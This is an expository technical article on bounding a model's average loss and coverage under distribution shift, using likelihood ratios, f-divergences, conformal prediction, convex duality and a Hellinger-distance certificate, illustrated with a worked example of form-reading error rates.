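# Bounding a model's performance under distribution shift with f-divergences and likelihood ratios

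## Calibration data, test data and the likelihood ratio between them

Developers measure a machine-learning model's performance by running it on labelled examples and counting its errors. The resulting error rate describes performance on the distribution that produced those examples, and it applies to later data only if they come from the same distribution. A change in the distribution is called distribution shift. One family of methods measures the distance between the two distributions and combines it with the measured performance to bound performance in use. The usual distances are f-divergences, which average a convex function of the likelihood ratio, the ratio between the probabilities of the same data under the two distributions. The likelihood ratio itself gives more precise results when it is known.

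Shift occurs even where people try to prevent it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which Benjamin Recht and three co-authors built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new test sets was lower than the published figures, by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% for ImageNet.

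### Average loss and coverage

The labelled data came from the calibration distribution P, and the data in use will come from the test distribution Q. An outcome is a pair (x, y) of an input and its true label. A loss ℓ(x, y) is a non-negative number that measures how badly the model does on that pair; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. We want to know the average loss under Q, written E_Q[ℓ], but we have labels only for data from P. From Q we may have some unlabelled inputs, or no data at all.

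Some models return a set of candidate labels instead of a single answer. For these models, the quantity to bound is coverage, the probability under Q that the set contains the true label. Once the rule for building the sets is fixed, we can assign a loss of 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 when it contains it. The average loss under Q is then one minus the coverage, so an upper bound on average loss gives a lower bound on coverage.

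In a constructed example, a model reads forms that are typed, handwritten or damaged. The mix of forms changes between calibration and use, but the model's error rate on each type stays the same.

| Form | Share under P | Share under Q | Ratio Q/P | Error rate | Part of error under P | Part of error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Handwritten | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.38 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
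| Damaged | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| All | 1 | 1 | | | 0.047 | 0.090 |

The error rate nearly doubles, from 4.7% to 9.0%, although the model has not changed. Damaged forms account for 3.6 percentage points of the 4.3-point increase, and they made up only 1% of the calibration forms. A prediction set containing only the model's answer covers the truth 95.3% of the time under P and 91.0% under Q.

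### The change-of-measure identity

The likelihood ratio w is how many times as likely an outcome is under Q as under P. For a finite list of outcomes, it is the probability under Q divided by the probability under P, as in the table's fourth column. For continuous data, it is the ratio of the two densities, q/p. The Radon–Nikodym derivative dQ/dP is the general form, which covers both cases and mixtures of them. It exists when Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, which means that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) puts this more intuitively, saying that whatever is impossible under P is also impossible under Q.

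With the ratio in hand, an average under Q becomes an average under P. Let p and q be the densities of P and Q against some common reference measure (the even mixture of P and Q always works as one). Split the integral according to whether p is positive:

E_Q[ℓ] = ∫ ℓ q = ∫_{p>0} ℓ (q/p) p + ∫_{p=0} ℓ q = E_P[w · ℓ] + 0.

Only the last step, setting the integral over the region where p = 0 to zero, needs Q ≪ P. That region has probability zero under P, so by absolute continuity it has probability zero under Q, and the integral is zero for any loss. In the forms example, the identity gives 0.70 · 0.71 · 0.02 + 0.29 · 1.38 · 0.10 + 0.01 · 10 · 0.40 = 0.090, up to rounding in the ratios. Every number on the left comes from calibration data except the ratios 0.71, 1.38 and 10. Setting ℓ = 1 gives E_P[w] = 1, so a useful check is that the likelihood ratio averages to one over the calibration distribution.

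Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, proves a version of the identity that does not assume Q ≪ P. In that version, the reweighted average E_P[w · ℓ] equals the average under Q of the loss restricted to outcomes whose ratio is finite, so it omits any loss on outcomes where P has no mass. Because losses are non-negative, reweighting can understate the test loss but cannot overstate it.

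Verdú also gives a way to measure the uncovered mass ε, the share of Q that lies where P has probability zero. Among all events that have probability one under P, the smallest probability under Q is 1 − ε. Any Q can then be written as Q = (1 − ε)Q₁ + εQ₀. Q₁ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and it is the only part that calibration data bear on. Q₀ is concentrated on an event that has probability zero under P.

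### Why equal supports are not enough

Papers on distribution shift often state the requirement as "the supports overlap" or "P and Q have the same support", but these conditions are looser than absolute continuity. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses the standard definition of a distribution's support, which is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. The support therefore depends only on which neighbourhoods have positive probability, whereas absolute continuity concerns all events.

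Suppose the input is a brightness reading between 0 and 1. Under P the reading is uniform. Under Q the sensor jams half the time and returns exactly 0.5, and otherwise the reading is uniform. Both distributions have support [0, 1], since every interval in that range has positive probability under each. But Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, because a reading of exactly 0.5 has probability zero under P and one half under Q. The uncovered mass is therefore 0.5. A model that errs only at exactly 0.5 has a test error of 50% but a calibration error of 0, however much calibration data is drawn from P.

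Conversely, P and Q can have different supports without violating absolute continuity. If Q contained only typed forms, the ratio would be zero on handwritten and damaged ones, and the identity would still hold. Absolute continuity fails only when some outcome is possible in use but impossible in calibration. It always fails when a point of Q's support lies outside P's, because some neighbourhood of that point has probability zero under P and positive probability under Q.

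*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes a stronger assumption, "sufficient support", which requires the calibration density to stay above a fixed positive bound wherever test inputs can occur. Importance-weighted estimates have high variance when this bound is low. *Factorizable Joint Shift* describes this vocabulary as ambiguous, because some authors who use it also suggest collecting more samples to increase the overlap. More samples from P could not help if the missing events were impossible under P, so these authors presumably mean that the events are rare. In the forms example, Q ≪ P holds, yet a calibration sample of 100 forms has about a 37% chance of containing no damaged form.

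*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of density ratios across the sciences, separates three conditions that the phrase "weak support" tends to conflate. In the notation above, non-coverage means that Q ≪ P fails. Thin overlap means that Q ≪ P holds but the ratio has no upper bound. Singularity means that P and Q share no mass, or that one of them sits on a lower-dimensional set. The survey treats non-coverage and singularity as one failure at different scales. This fits Verdú's decomposition, where the uncovered piece Q₀ is singular to P and total singularity is the case ε = 1. Under thin overlap, the identity still holds exactly, but the number of samples needed to use it becomes a problem.

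### f-divergences

An f-divergence condenses the whole likelihood ratio into one number. Choose a convex function f on the positive numbers with f(1) = 0. When Q ≪ P,

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

If Q = P, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. The divergence is never negative, because Jensen's inequality gives E_P[f(w)] ≥ f(E_P[w]) = f(1) = 0. When Q ≪ P fails, the general definition adds a term for the mass that Q places where P has none. Most work in this field uses one of four choices of f.

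| Divergence | f(t) | Written with densities | Forms example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t | ∫ q log(q/p) | 0.191 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | ∫ (q − p)²/p | 0.909 |
| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | ½∫∣q − p∣ | 0.200 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | ½∫(√p − √q)² | 0.036 |

The logarithm is natural. The four numbers are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but we can compare how much each outcome contributes to each divergence. Damaged forms contribute 0.81 of the 0.909 in chi-squared, because squaring gives a large weight to their ratio of 10, but only 0.045 of the 0.200 in total variation. The choice of divergence can matter much more than this. If P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Q is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, then Q ≪ P and the KL divergence is only 0.15, but the chi-squared divergence is infinite.

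The order of P and Q also matters. D_f(Q‖P) averages over P and divides by p, so it is highly sensitive to the dangerous outcomes, which are rare in calibration and common in use. Exchanging P and Q in the forms example reduces the chi-squared divergence from 0.909 to 0.19.

Papers define these divergences differently. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, define total variation with f(t) = ∣t − 1∣, which makes it twice the value in the table. Cauchois and colleagues use ½(t − 1)² for chi-squared, so the chi-squared divergence in the forms example would be about 0.45 under their definition. However, Sason and Verdú note that adding any multiple of t − 1 to f leaves the divergence unchanged, which follows from E_P[w] = 1. So t² − 1 also generates chi-squared, and 1 − √t also generates squared Hellinger.

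### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the standard way to build prediction sets with a coverage guarantee, and much of the work on shift starts from it. The method fits a model on one part of the data and sets aside n labelled examples for calibration. A score s(x, y) measures how badly a candidate label y fits the model's prediction at x; in regression, it is often the distance between y and the prediction. The threshold is the calibration score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest, where α is the tolerated rate of misses. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the test score is equally likely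 to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that this guarantee holds for any data distribution, sample size and model, though a poor model yields large sets. The probability is an average over inputs and over draws of the calibration data, so coverage for a particular kind of input can be much lower. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, give a typical calibration size of between 10/α and 100/α examples, which is 100 to 1,000 for 90% coverage.

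When Q differs from P, the calibration and test data are no longer exchangeable, and coverage can fall below its nominal level. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured this loss of coverage on 1,503 records of the noise made by NASA airfoils, with five input variables. Over 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They then built a shifted test set by resampling the first with probabilities proportional to a known exponential function of two of the inputs. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% covered 90.2% of the ordinary test points and 82.2% of the shifted ones. Cauchois and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random forests on nine regression datasets and a nominal coverage of 95%. They tilted the input distribution along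 the direction in which the inputs varied most, and found that even small tilts often pushed coverage below its nominal level, sometimes far below. The likelihood ratio is known in both experiments because the shifts are artificial. Both also left the relation between inputs and labels unchanged, so they show a milder kind of shift than many deployments will face.

### Covariate shift and changes in labels given inputs

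That milder kind has a name. Under covariate shift the inputs change distribution, from P_X to Q_X, while the distribution of the label given the input stays the same. The common factor then cancels from the likelihood ratio:

w(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x) / (p(x) p(y | x)) = q(x) / p(x).

Under covariate shift, the likelihood ratio depends only on the input, so it can be learned without test labels. Under label shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs given each label does not, so the ratio depends only on the label y. In a general shift, the ratio depends on both the input and the label.

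If the distribution of the label given the input changes, a ratio computed from inputs gives the wrong answer, and the mistake can't be detected from the inputs. For example, if the office redesigns its form so that a box has a new meaning, and the model's error rate on handwritten forms rises from 0.10 to 0.15 as a result, the true test error becomes 0.110, but reweighting by type of form still gives 0.090.

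Whether a shift counts as covariate shift also depends on what we record as the input. Suppose handwriting becomes sloppier but the correct reading of any given image stays the same. This is covariate shift if the input is the full image, but not if the input is only the type of form, because the error rate on handwritten forms has changed. More detailed inputs make the covariate shift assumption more plausible but the likelihood ratio harder to learn. Cauchois and colleagues are sceptical of the assumption in general, citing Michael Jordan's argument that covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially where unobserved factors influence both inputs and labels.

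The assumption also depends on coverage of the inputs. Chen and Xia point out that P determines the distribution of labels given inputs only up to events of probability zero under P. Outside the calibration support, the "calibration" label distribution can be anything, so calibration data cannot confirm or refute the claim that it has not changed there. Chen and Xia show that any average of it over such a region is also arbitrary.

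### Three states of knowledge about the shift

What a practitioner can do depends on how much they know about w.

The easiest case is when the ratio is known, for example because the office has intake records for both periods or the calibration team chose its own sampling rates. The practitioner can then estimate the test loss by averaging w · ℓ over the calibration examples, and weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to adjust for coverage. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) requires only Q_X ≪ P_X and a known ratio for weighted conformal prediction to be valid, but one of its concentration bounds also requires the ratio to be bounded. This is a stronger assumption, because a ratio can be finite at every point and still have no upper limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the known-ratio approach to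 general losses and warns that large ratios may require larger calibration samples. In the forms example, the calibration set has few damaged forms, and each one counts ten times.

More often the ratio is unknown but can be estimated. The office has a stack of new forms that nobody has transcribed, and sorting them by type gives an estimate of each type's share under Q. The forms don't need to be transcribed because, under covariate shift, the ratio depends only on the input x. Angelopoulos and colleagues name covariate shift and label shift as the main cases in which estimation is feasible. Under a general shift, the ratio also involves the dependence between x and y, which can't be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Any error in the estimated ratio carries over into bounds that use it.

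In the third case, there are no test data yet, or no reason to assume covariate shift, and the practitioner can commit only to a limit on the size of the shift. Cauchois and colleagues fix an f-divergence and a radius ρ, and require coverage under every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, whether the change is in the inputs, the labels or both. The guarantee applies to the actual test distribution only if ρ is large enough to include it. The office's actual mix of forms has a chi-squared divergence of 0.909 in the table, so a radius of 1 would include it but a radius of 0.5 would not.

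## Turning a divergence into a bound on average loss

If Q lies close to P, the average loss under Q cannot be much higher than it was in calibration. To make this precise, we fix a radius ρ and find the largest average loss among all distributions within it:

U(ρ) = sup { E_Q[ℓ] : D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }.

If the test distribution lies within the radius, the model's average loss on it is at most U(ρ). Any larger number is also a valid bound, and several well-known inequalities give a larger number because it is easier to compute. We call a bound sharp if it equals U(ρ).

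The search for the worst distribution in a neighbourhood is the central step of distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on inventories with uncertain demand. Researchers in the field usually want a decision that performs well in the worst case, whereas we keep the model fixed and only want to know how bad the worst case is.

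Throughout, the loss lies between 0 and M, and μ and σ² are its mean and variance under P. In the forms example, M = 1, μ = 0.047 and σ² = 0.047 · 0.953 ≈ 0.045. We set each radius equal to the actual divergence between P and Q, the smallest valid radius, because it gives the tightest bound.

### Bounds from the ratio, total variation, chi-squared and KL

The simplest bound uses the largest value of the likelihood ratio, w_max. Since E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[w · ℓ] and w never exceeds w_max,

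E_Q[ℓ] ≤ w_max · μ.

The largest ratio in the forms example is 10, for damaged forms, so this bound is 0.47, while the true test error is 0.090. The bound must hold even if every error falls on outcomes that become ten times as common. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, treat the same inequality as the standard one for excess squared error in regression, and argue that it can be too pessimistic. They study predictors that add a function of a simple feature to a function of a complex one. For these, they multiply only the error in the simple part by the maximum ratio of the joint inputs. They multiply the remaining error by the maximum ratio of the complex feature alone, which may be much smaller. Separating the errors this way introduces a factor of two into the bound.

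Total variation is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. Moving a unit of probability raises the average loss by at most M, which gives

E_Q[ℓ] − μ = ∫ ℓ (q − p) ≤ M ∫_{q>p} (q − p) = M · TV.

For the forms, the bound is 0.047 + 0.200 = 0.247. Kuhn and colleagues also give the exact worst case for total variation. The worst distribution moves the fraction TV of P's probability with the smallest losses to an outcome with the largest possible loss. The bound μ + M · TV therefore equals the worst case when the moved probability all had zero loss, as it does for a model that is usually right, and is somewhat loose otherwise.

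For chi-squared, we start from an exact expression for the increase. Because w averages to one under P,

E_Q[ℓ] − μ = E_P[(w − 1)(ℓ − μ)],

which is the covariance between the ratio and the loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w under P is the chi-squared divergence, so

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + √(σ² · χ²).

For the forms, the bound is 0.047 + √(0.0448 · 0.909) = 0.249. It does not depend on the maximum loss M, so it also holds for unbounded losses with finite variance.

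The KL bound rests on an inequality of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For any bounded function g,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(g)].

To prove it, reweight P in proportion to exp(g) and call the result P_g. Writing out the definition gives KL(Q‖P_g) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[g] + log E_P[exp(g)]. The left side cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. Now take g = tℓ for some positive number t and divide by t:

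E_Q[ℓ] ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(tℓ)] ) / t.

Every t gives a valid bound, so we choose the t that gives the smallest one. If t is too small, dividing by t inflates the KL term, and if t is too large, the highest losses dominate the exponential average. For the forms, the best t is about 1.77, which gives a bound of 0.224.

Many papers use a simpler version, which replaces log E_P[exp(t(ℓ − μ))] with the upper bound t²M²/8 that Hoeffding's lemma gives for any loss between 0 and M. Minimising over t then gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + M√(KL/2), which is 0.356 for the forms. This bound is much looser because Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest variance such a loss could have, M²/4 = 0.25, while the actual variance is 0.045. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, extend the simpler form beyond bounded losses by showing that a bound proportional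 to √KL holds whenever log E_P[exp(t(ℓ − μ))] grows at most quadratically in t.

### The convex dual

All the f-divergence bounds above come from one formula. For f convex, define its conjugate f*(s) as the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. Then

U(ρ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 and λ₀ of { λ₀ + λρ + E_P[ λ f*((ℓ − λ₀)/λ) ] }.

The derivation is short. Take any ratio w that averages to one and satisfies E_P[f(w)] ≤ ρ. Adding λ(ρ − E_P[f(w)]) and λ₀(1 − E_P[w]) to E_P[w · ℓ] cannot make it smaller, since the former is non-negative and the latter is zero. Rearranging the sum gives

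E_P[w · ℓ] ≤ λ₀ + λρ + E_P[ w(ℓ − λ₀) − λ f(w) ].

The formula now includes the constraints on w, so we can choose w separately for each outcome. The largest possible value of the bracket is λ f*((ℓ − λ₀)/λ). We now search over two numbers, λ and λ₀, instead of all distributions, and every choice of them gives a valid bound. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the best choice gives U(ρ) exactly, provided ρ is positive and f is continuous at 1. If f has a finite slope at infinity and Q may put mass where P has none, λ and λ₀ must also satisfy λ₀ + λ f'(∞) ≥ sup ℓ, with the supremum taken over all possible outcomes.

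The number λ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as we enlarge the radius. If we normalise f so that f'(1) = 0, the worst distribution makes outcomes with losses above λ₀ more likely and outcomes with losses below it less likely.

For chi-squared, the minimum is at λ₀ = μ, the mean loss, and λ = σ/(2√ρ), where λ is the multiplier on the divergence constraint. Substituting these values gives the bound μ + σ√ρ. In the forms example λ is about 0.11, so raising the radius ρ by 0.1 raises the bound by about 0.011. The worst-case likelihood ratio is 1 + (ℓ − μ)√ρ/σ. If this formula is negative for the smallest losses, no such distribution exists, and the exact dual gives a smaller value than the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. For KL, minimising over λ₀ gives the Donsker–Varadhan bound with t = 1/λ.

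The dual uses the model only through its losses on data from P, so a practitioner doesn't need the model's weights, its gradients or even the inputs. Agrawal and Horel reach the same conclusion from the opposite direction. They ask how large the divergence must be if the mean loss has risen by a given amount. Their answer depends on a generalisation of log E_P[exp(t(ℓ − μ))]. This generalisation is a one-variable convex minimisation that standard stochastic gradient methods can solve.

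*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) applies the idea to whole users instead of single examples. A server collects from each user's device the model's average loss on that user's private data, then bounds the average loss on a different population of users. If an f-divergence limits the difference between the two populations, the server needs only these ordinary losses to compute the bound, and the private data stay on the devices. The paper criticises methods that add to the average loss a fixed gap that depends only on the radius, because such a gap does not reflect how robust the particular model is. The total variation bound for a loss in [0, M] adds a gap of this kind, whereas the chi-squared bound adds less for a model whose losses vary less.

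### Why two coins are enough for error rates

When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, we can skip the dual. Let a be the error rate under P and b the error rate under Q. The ratio w may vary a great deal among the errors, but its average over them is b/a, and its average over the right answers is (1 − b)/(1 − a). Jensen's inequality says that replacing a varying quantity by its average cannot increase the average of a convex function, so

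D_f(Q‖P) ≥ a f(b/a) + (1 − a) f((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

The right side is the divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability b and one with probability a. Every test distribution with error rate b is at least this far from P. One distribution attains the minimum, namely the one that multiplies the probability of every error by b/a and of every right answer by (1 − b)/(1 − a). The largest error rate within radius ρ is therefore the b above a that solves

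a f(b/a) + (1 − a) f((1 − b)/(1 − a)) = ρ.

The left side is zero at b = a and does not fall as b increases, so the solution can be found by bisection. If the left side is still below ρ at b = 1, the bound is vacuous. With a = 0.047, this happens when ρ exceeds 20.3 for chi-squared or 3.06 for KL.

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) derive this equation in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* for the probability that a quantity such as an insurance claim exceeds a high threshold. Their proof uses the dual problem, and the optimal likelihood ratio again takes only two values, one above the threshold and one below. The same argument applies when the event is a model's error.

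For chi-squared, solving the equation gives b = a + √(a(1 − a)ρ). This equals the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is sharp for error rates. The distribution that attains 0.249 in the forms example makes every error 5.3 times as likely and every right answer 0.79 times as likely. The optimised KL bound is also sharp for error rates.

The two-coin equation also gives a valid bound for any loss between 0 and M. For each outcome, suppose we toss a coin that lands heads with probability ℓ/M. The tosses depend on the outcome in the same way under P and Q, so they leave the divergence unchanged, and the probability of heads is E[ℓ]/M. We can then solve the equation with a = μ/M and multiply the answer by M. The bound may not be sharp, because it discards everything about the loss except its mean.

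### How loose the bounds are in the forms example

The next table gives the error bound for each measure of shift. The last two columns keep the same P and Q and change only the model's calibration error rate.

| Measure | Size of shift | Bound at 4.7% error | Bound at 0.1% error | Bound at 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 10 | 0.470 | 0.010 | vacuous |
| Chi-squared | 0.909 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.581 |
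| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.201 | 0.400 |
| KL | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.476 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.036 | 0.220 | 0.088 | 0.448 |

No measure gives the lowest bound at every error rate. For a very accurate model, the maximum ratio gives by far the lowest bound because it multiplies an already tiny error rate by ten, whereas total variation adds 0.2 however accurate the model is. At an error rate of 20%, the ranking of the measures is almost reversed.

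For a model with an error rate of 4.7% before the shift, even the best bound is more than twice the true test error of 9.0%. Each of these bounds is sharp for error rates, but a divergence measures only the size of the shift, not whether it favours outcomes that the model gets wrong. A model with an error rate of 4.7% on every type of form would have the same bounds, and its test error would stay at 4.7%.

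By the covariance formula, the true increase of 0.043 is the product of the standard deviation of the ratio (0.953), the standard deviation of the loss (0.212) and the correlation between the ratio and the loss (0.21). Cauchy–Schwarz replaces the correlation with 1, so it overstates the increase by a factor of 4.7.

Part of the slack comes from condensing the whole ratio into one number. Suppose we know the ratio for each type of form but not where the errors are. With a calibration error of 4.7%, in the worst case the model gets every damaged form wrong and makes its other errors on handwritten forms. The test error would then be 0.10 + 0.037 · 1.38 = 0.151, well below all five bounds.

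Much of the rest arises because the radius includes distributions that make errors more common within each type of form, whereas the shift in the example changes only the mix of types. If we assume covariate shift with the type as the input, we can replace the loss with the model's error rate on each type. These rates have a variance of only 0.0026 under P, compared with 0.045 for the individual losses, so the chi-squared bound falls from 0.249 to 0.047 + √(0.0026 · 0.909) ≈ 0.095, very close to the true value. This improvement also requires reliable error rates for each type, including the rare damaged forms.

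### A Hellinger certificate for black-box models

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of bound into a certificate for large neural networks. Most earlier certificates used the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move as well as how much of it moves. Those certificates required limits on how quickly the model's output or its gradient could change, which are hard to compute for large networks. Weber and colleagues report that the largest dataset in that earlier work was MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits. Their certificate requires only a bounded loss and its mean and variance.

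The proof represents each distribution by the square root of its density. Because densities integrate to one, these square roots are vectors of length one. The inner product of √p and √q is 1 − H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance, so a small distance means a small angle between the vectors. Let g = M − ℓ, the amount by which the loss falls short of its maximum. The inner product of √p with g√p is the average of g under P, which we can estimate from calibration data.

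The argument then considers three vectors: √q, √p and g√p. Their Gram matrix is the table of all their inner products, and its determinant can never be negative. This limits how the vectors can lie relative to one another: if √q is close to √p, and we know the position of g√p relative to √p, then √q cannot point in an arbitrary direction relative to g√p. The only unknown entry is the inner product x of √q with g√p, and the determinant is quadratic in x. With ρ as the limit on H², solving the quadratic gives

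x ≥ (1 − ρ)(M − μ) − σ√(ρ(2 − ρ)).

Finally, Cauchy–Schwarz says that x² is at most E_P[g] · E_Q[g]. This gives a lower bound on E_Q[g], and therefore an upper bound on the loss:

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ μ + 2σ(1 − ρ)√(ρ(2 − ρ)) + ρ(2 − ρ)[ M − μ − σ²/(M − μ) ].

Weber and colleagues state the result with the radius measured by H, so their ρ² is the ρ used here. The theorem requires

ρ ≤ 1 − [ 1 + (M − μ)²/σ² ]^(−1/2).

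At this limit, the lower bound on x is zero and the bound on the loss is M, so larger radii would give a vacuous bound anyway. The idea came from quantum chemistry, where researchers use Gram matrices to bound averages of physical quantities.

For error rates, the formula agrees with the two-coin solution and is sharp. In the forms example, its three terms are 0.047, 0.109 and 0.064, which add up to 0.220. Geometrically, the bound is sin²(θ + φ), where sin²θ is the calibration error rate and cos φ = 1 − ρ. For the forms, θ is 12.5° and φ is 15.5°. For losses that take more than two values, the quadratic and the Cauchy–Schwarz step cannot both be tight, so the certificate has some additional slack.

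For a model with a calibration error of 20%, the certified error is 32% at a Hellinger distance H of 0.1 and 60% at 0.3, and the certificate becomes vacuous at about 0.74.

#### Working from a finite sample

In practice we have n calibration losses and not the true mean and variance. We can't simply centre the neighbourhood on the sample, because any continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite list of points. Weber and colleagues instead compute upper confidence limits for the two quantities. With probability at least 1 − δ, both of the following hold, where μ̂ and S are the sample mean and standard deviation:

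μ ≤ μ̂ + M√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) and σ ≤ S + M√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 1)).

The certificate increases with both μ and σ as long as the radius is within its limit, so we can substitute these values into it. This is safer than using the corollary as printed, which omits the allowance for sampling error in the mean. At radius zero, the corollary would place the true average loss at or below the measured one. For 2,000 examples at 99% confidence, the missing allowance is about 0.036.

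If a sample of 2,000 forms had exactly the error rate of P, substitution would raise the Hellinger bound from 0.220 to 0.288. With 10,000 forms, the bound would be 0.251. We can get a tighter bound for error rates because their variance depends only on the mean. If we insert a one-sided 99% binomial confidence limit for the error rate into the two-coin equation, the bound is about 0.24 with 2,000 forms.

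#### The experiments

Weber and colleagues computed certificates at 99% confidence for two image classifiers, EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet (1,000 classes) and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 (10 classes). They did the same for two language models, BERT on 2,000 Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They computed upper and lower bounds on the classification error and on a smoother loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the radius grew. In 2022, these were the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind on ImageNet.

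To see how far real errors fall below the certificates, they also generated 100,000 shifted mixes of classes for CIFAR-10 and Yelp. Some mixes reduced or removed existing classes, and others added new ones. The error rates stayed clearly below the certified limits. As the forms example would suggest, the paper explains this gap by noting that random mixes are unlikely to be the worst ones and that the certificate also covers shifts that do more than change the mix of classes.

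The gap nearly vanished in an experiment built to make a model fail. In the training images of Colored MNIST, the digits 0–4 are green and 5–9 are red, and the test images have the colours reversed. A classifier trained to separate the two groups learns to rely on colour, so it does perfectly on the training distribution and fails on the reversed images. The researchers mixed the two distributions, with a share γ of ordinary images. Since the two have no images in common, H² between the original distribution and the mixture is 1 − √γ. For a calibration error of zero, the certificate reduces to ρ(2 − ρ), which here equals 1 − γ, exactly the error rate of a classifier that gets every reversed image wrong. The certificate was tight because the shift moved probability only onto images the model misclassifies.

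The last experiment compared the certificate with two that use the Wasserstein distance. The data came from two overlapping normal distributions in the plane, and the shift moved every point by the same amount, so that both distances had simple formulas. One of the Wasserstein certificates soon became vacuous as the shift grew, and both Wasserstein certificates loosened for wider or deeper networks. The Hellinger certificate hardly changed, since it depends on the network only through the mean and variance of its loss. The comparison used small networks and a shift whose Hellinger distance was known. In this example, a translation by four standard deviations already gives H² = 0.86, so a Hellinger bound is of little use once the points move far.

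The certificates also don't determine which radius applies to a deployment. Under covariate shift, one could in principle estimate the Hellinger distance from unlabelled test inputs, but Weber and colleagues describe doing so for realistic data as largely an open problem. Their plots therefore show what the error could be at each distance, but not how far away any particular test distribution is.

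### Choosing a divergence and converting between them

Bounding an error rate requires only the error rate on the calibration data, whichever divergence is used. For a general loss, total variation requires the mean and maximum of the calibration losses, chi-squared requires the mean and variance, Hellinger requires the mean, variance and maximum, and KL requires the average of exp(tℓ). This average can be hard to estimate when rare, very large losses dominate it.

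A larger difference is how accurately we can estimate the radius. Suppose the office estimates P from 1,000 calibration forms. On average ten are damaged, but about 7% of such samples contain five or fewer. If the sample has five damaged forms and five extra typed ones, and we know Q exactly, the estimates change as follows.

| Measure | True value | Estimate | Bound with true value | Bound with estimate |
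|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 10 | 20 | 0.470 | 0.940 |
| Chi-squared | 0.909 | 1.91 | 0.249 | 0.339 |
| KL | 0.191 | 0.256 | 0.224 | 0.259 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.247 | 0.252 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.220 | 0.242 |

The error in this example makes the bounds more conservative. A sample with too many damaged forms would instead make the chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio too small, so the bounds might fail. Total variation and Hellinger distance are much less sensitive to rare outcomes, so they need less data when the types are few and easy to identify. All of these quantities are much harder to estimate when the inputs are images or text.

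Sometimes we know a limit on one divergence and want to use a bound based on another. The following inequalities convert between them.

| From | To | Inequality | Actual value and converted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Total variation | TV ≤ √(KL/2) | 0.200 ≤ 0.309 |
| Chi-squared | Total variation | TV ≤ ½√χ² | 0.200 ≤ 0.477 |
| Squared Hellinger | Total variation | TV ≤ √(H²(2 − H²)) | 0.200 ≤ 0.267 |
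| Total variation | Squared Hellinger | H² ≤ TV | 0.036 ≤ 0.200 |
| KL | Squared Hellinger | H² ≤ 1 − exp(−KL/2) | 0.036 ≤ 0.091 |
| Chi-squared | KL | KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) | 0.191 ≤ 0.647 |
| Maximum ratio | Chi-squared | χ² ≤ w_max − 1 | 0.909 ≤ 9 |

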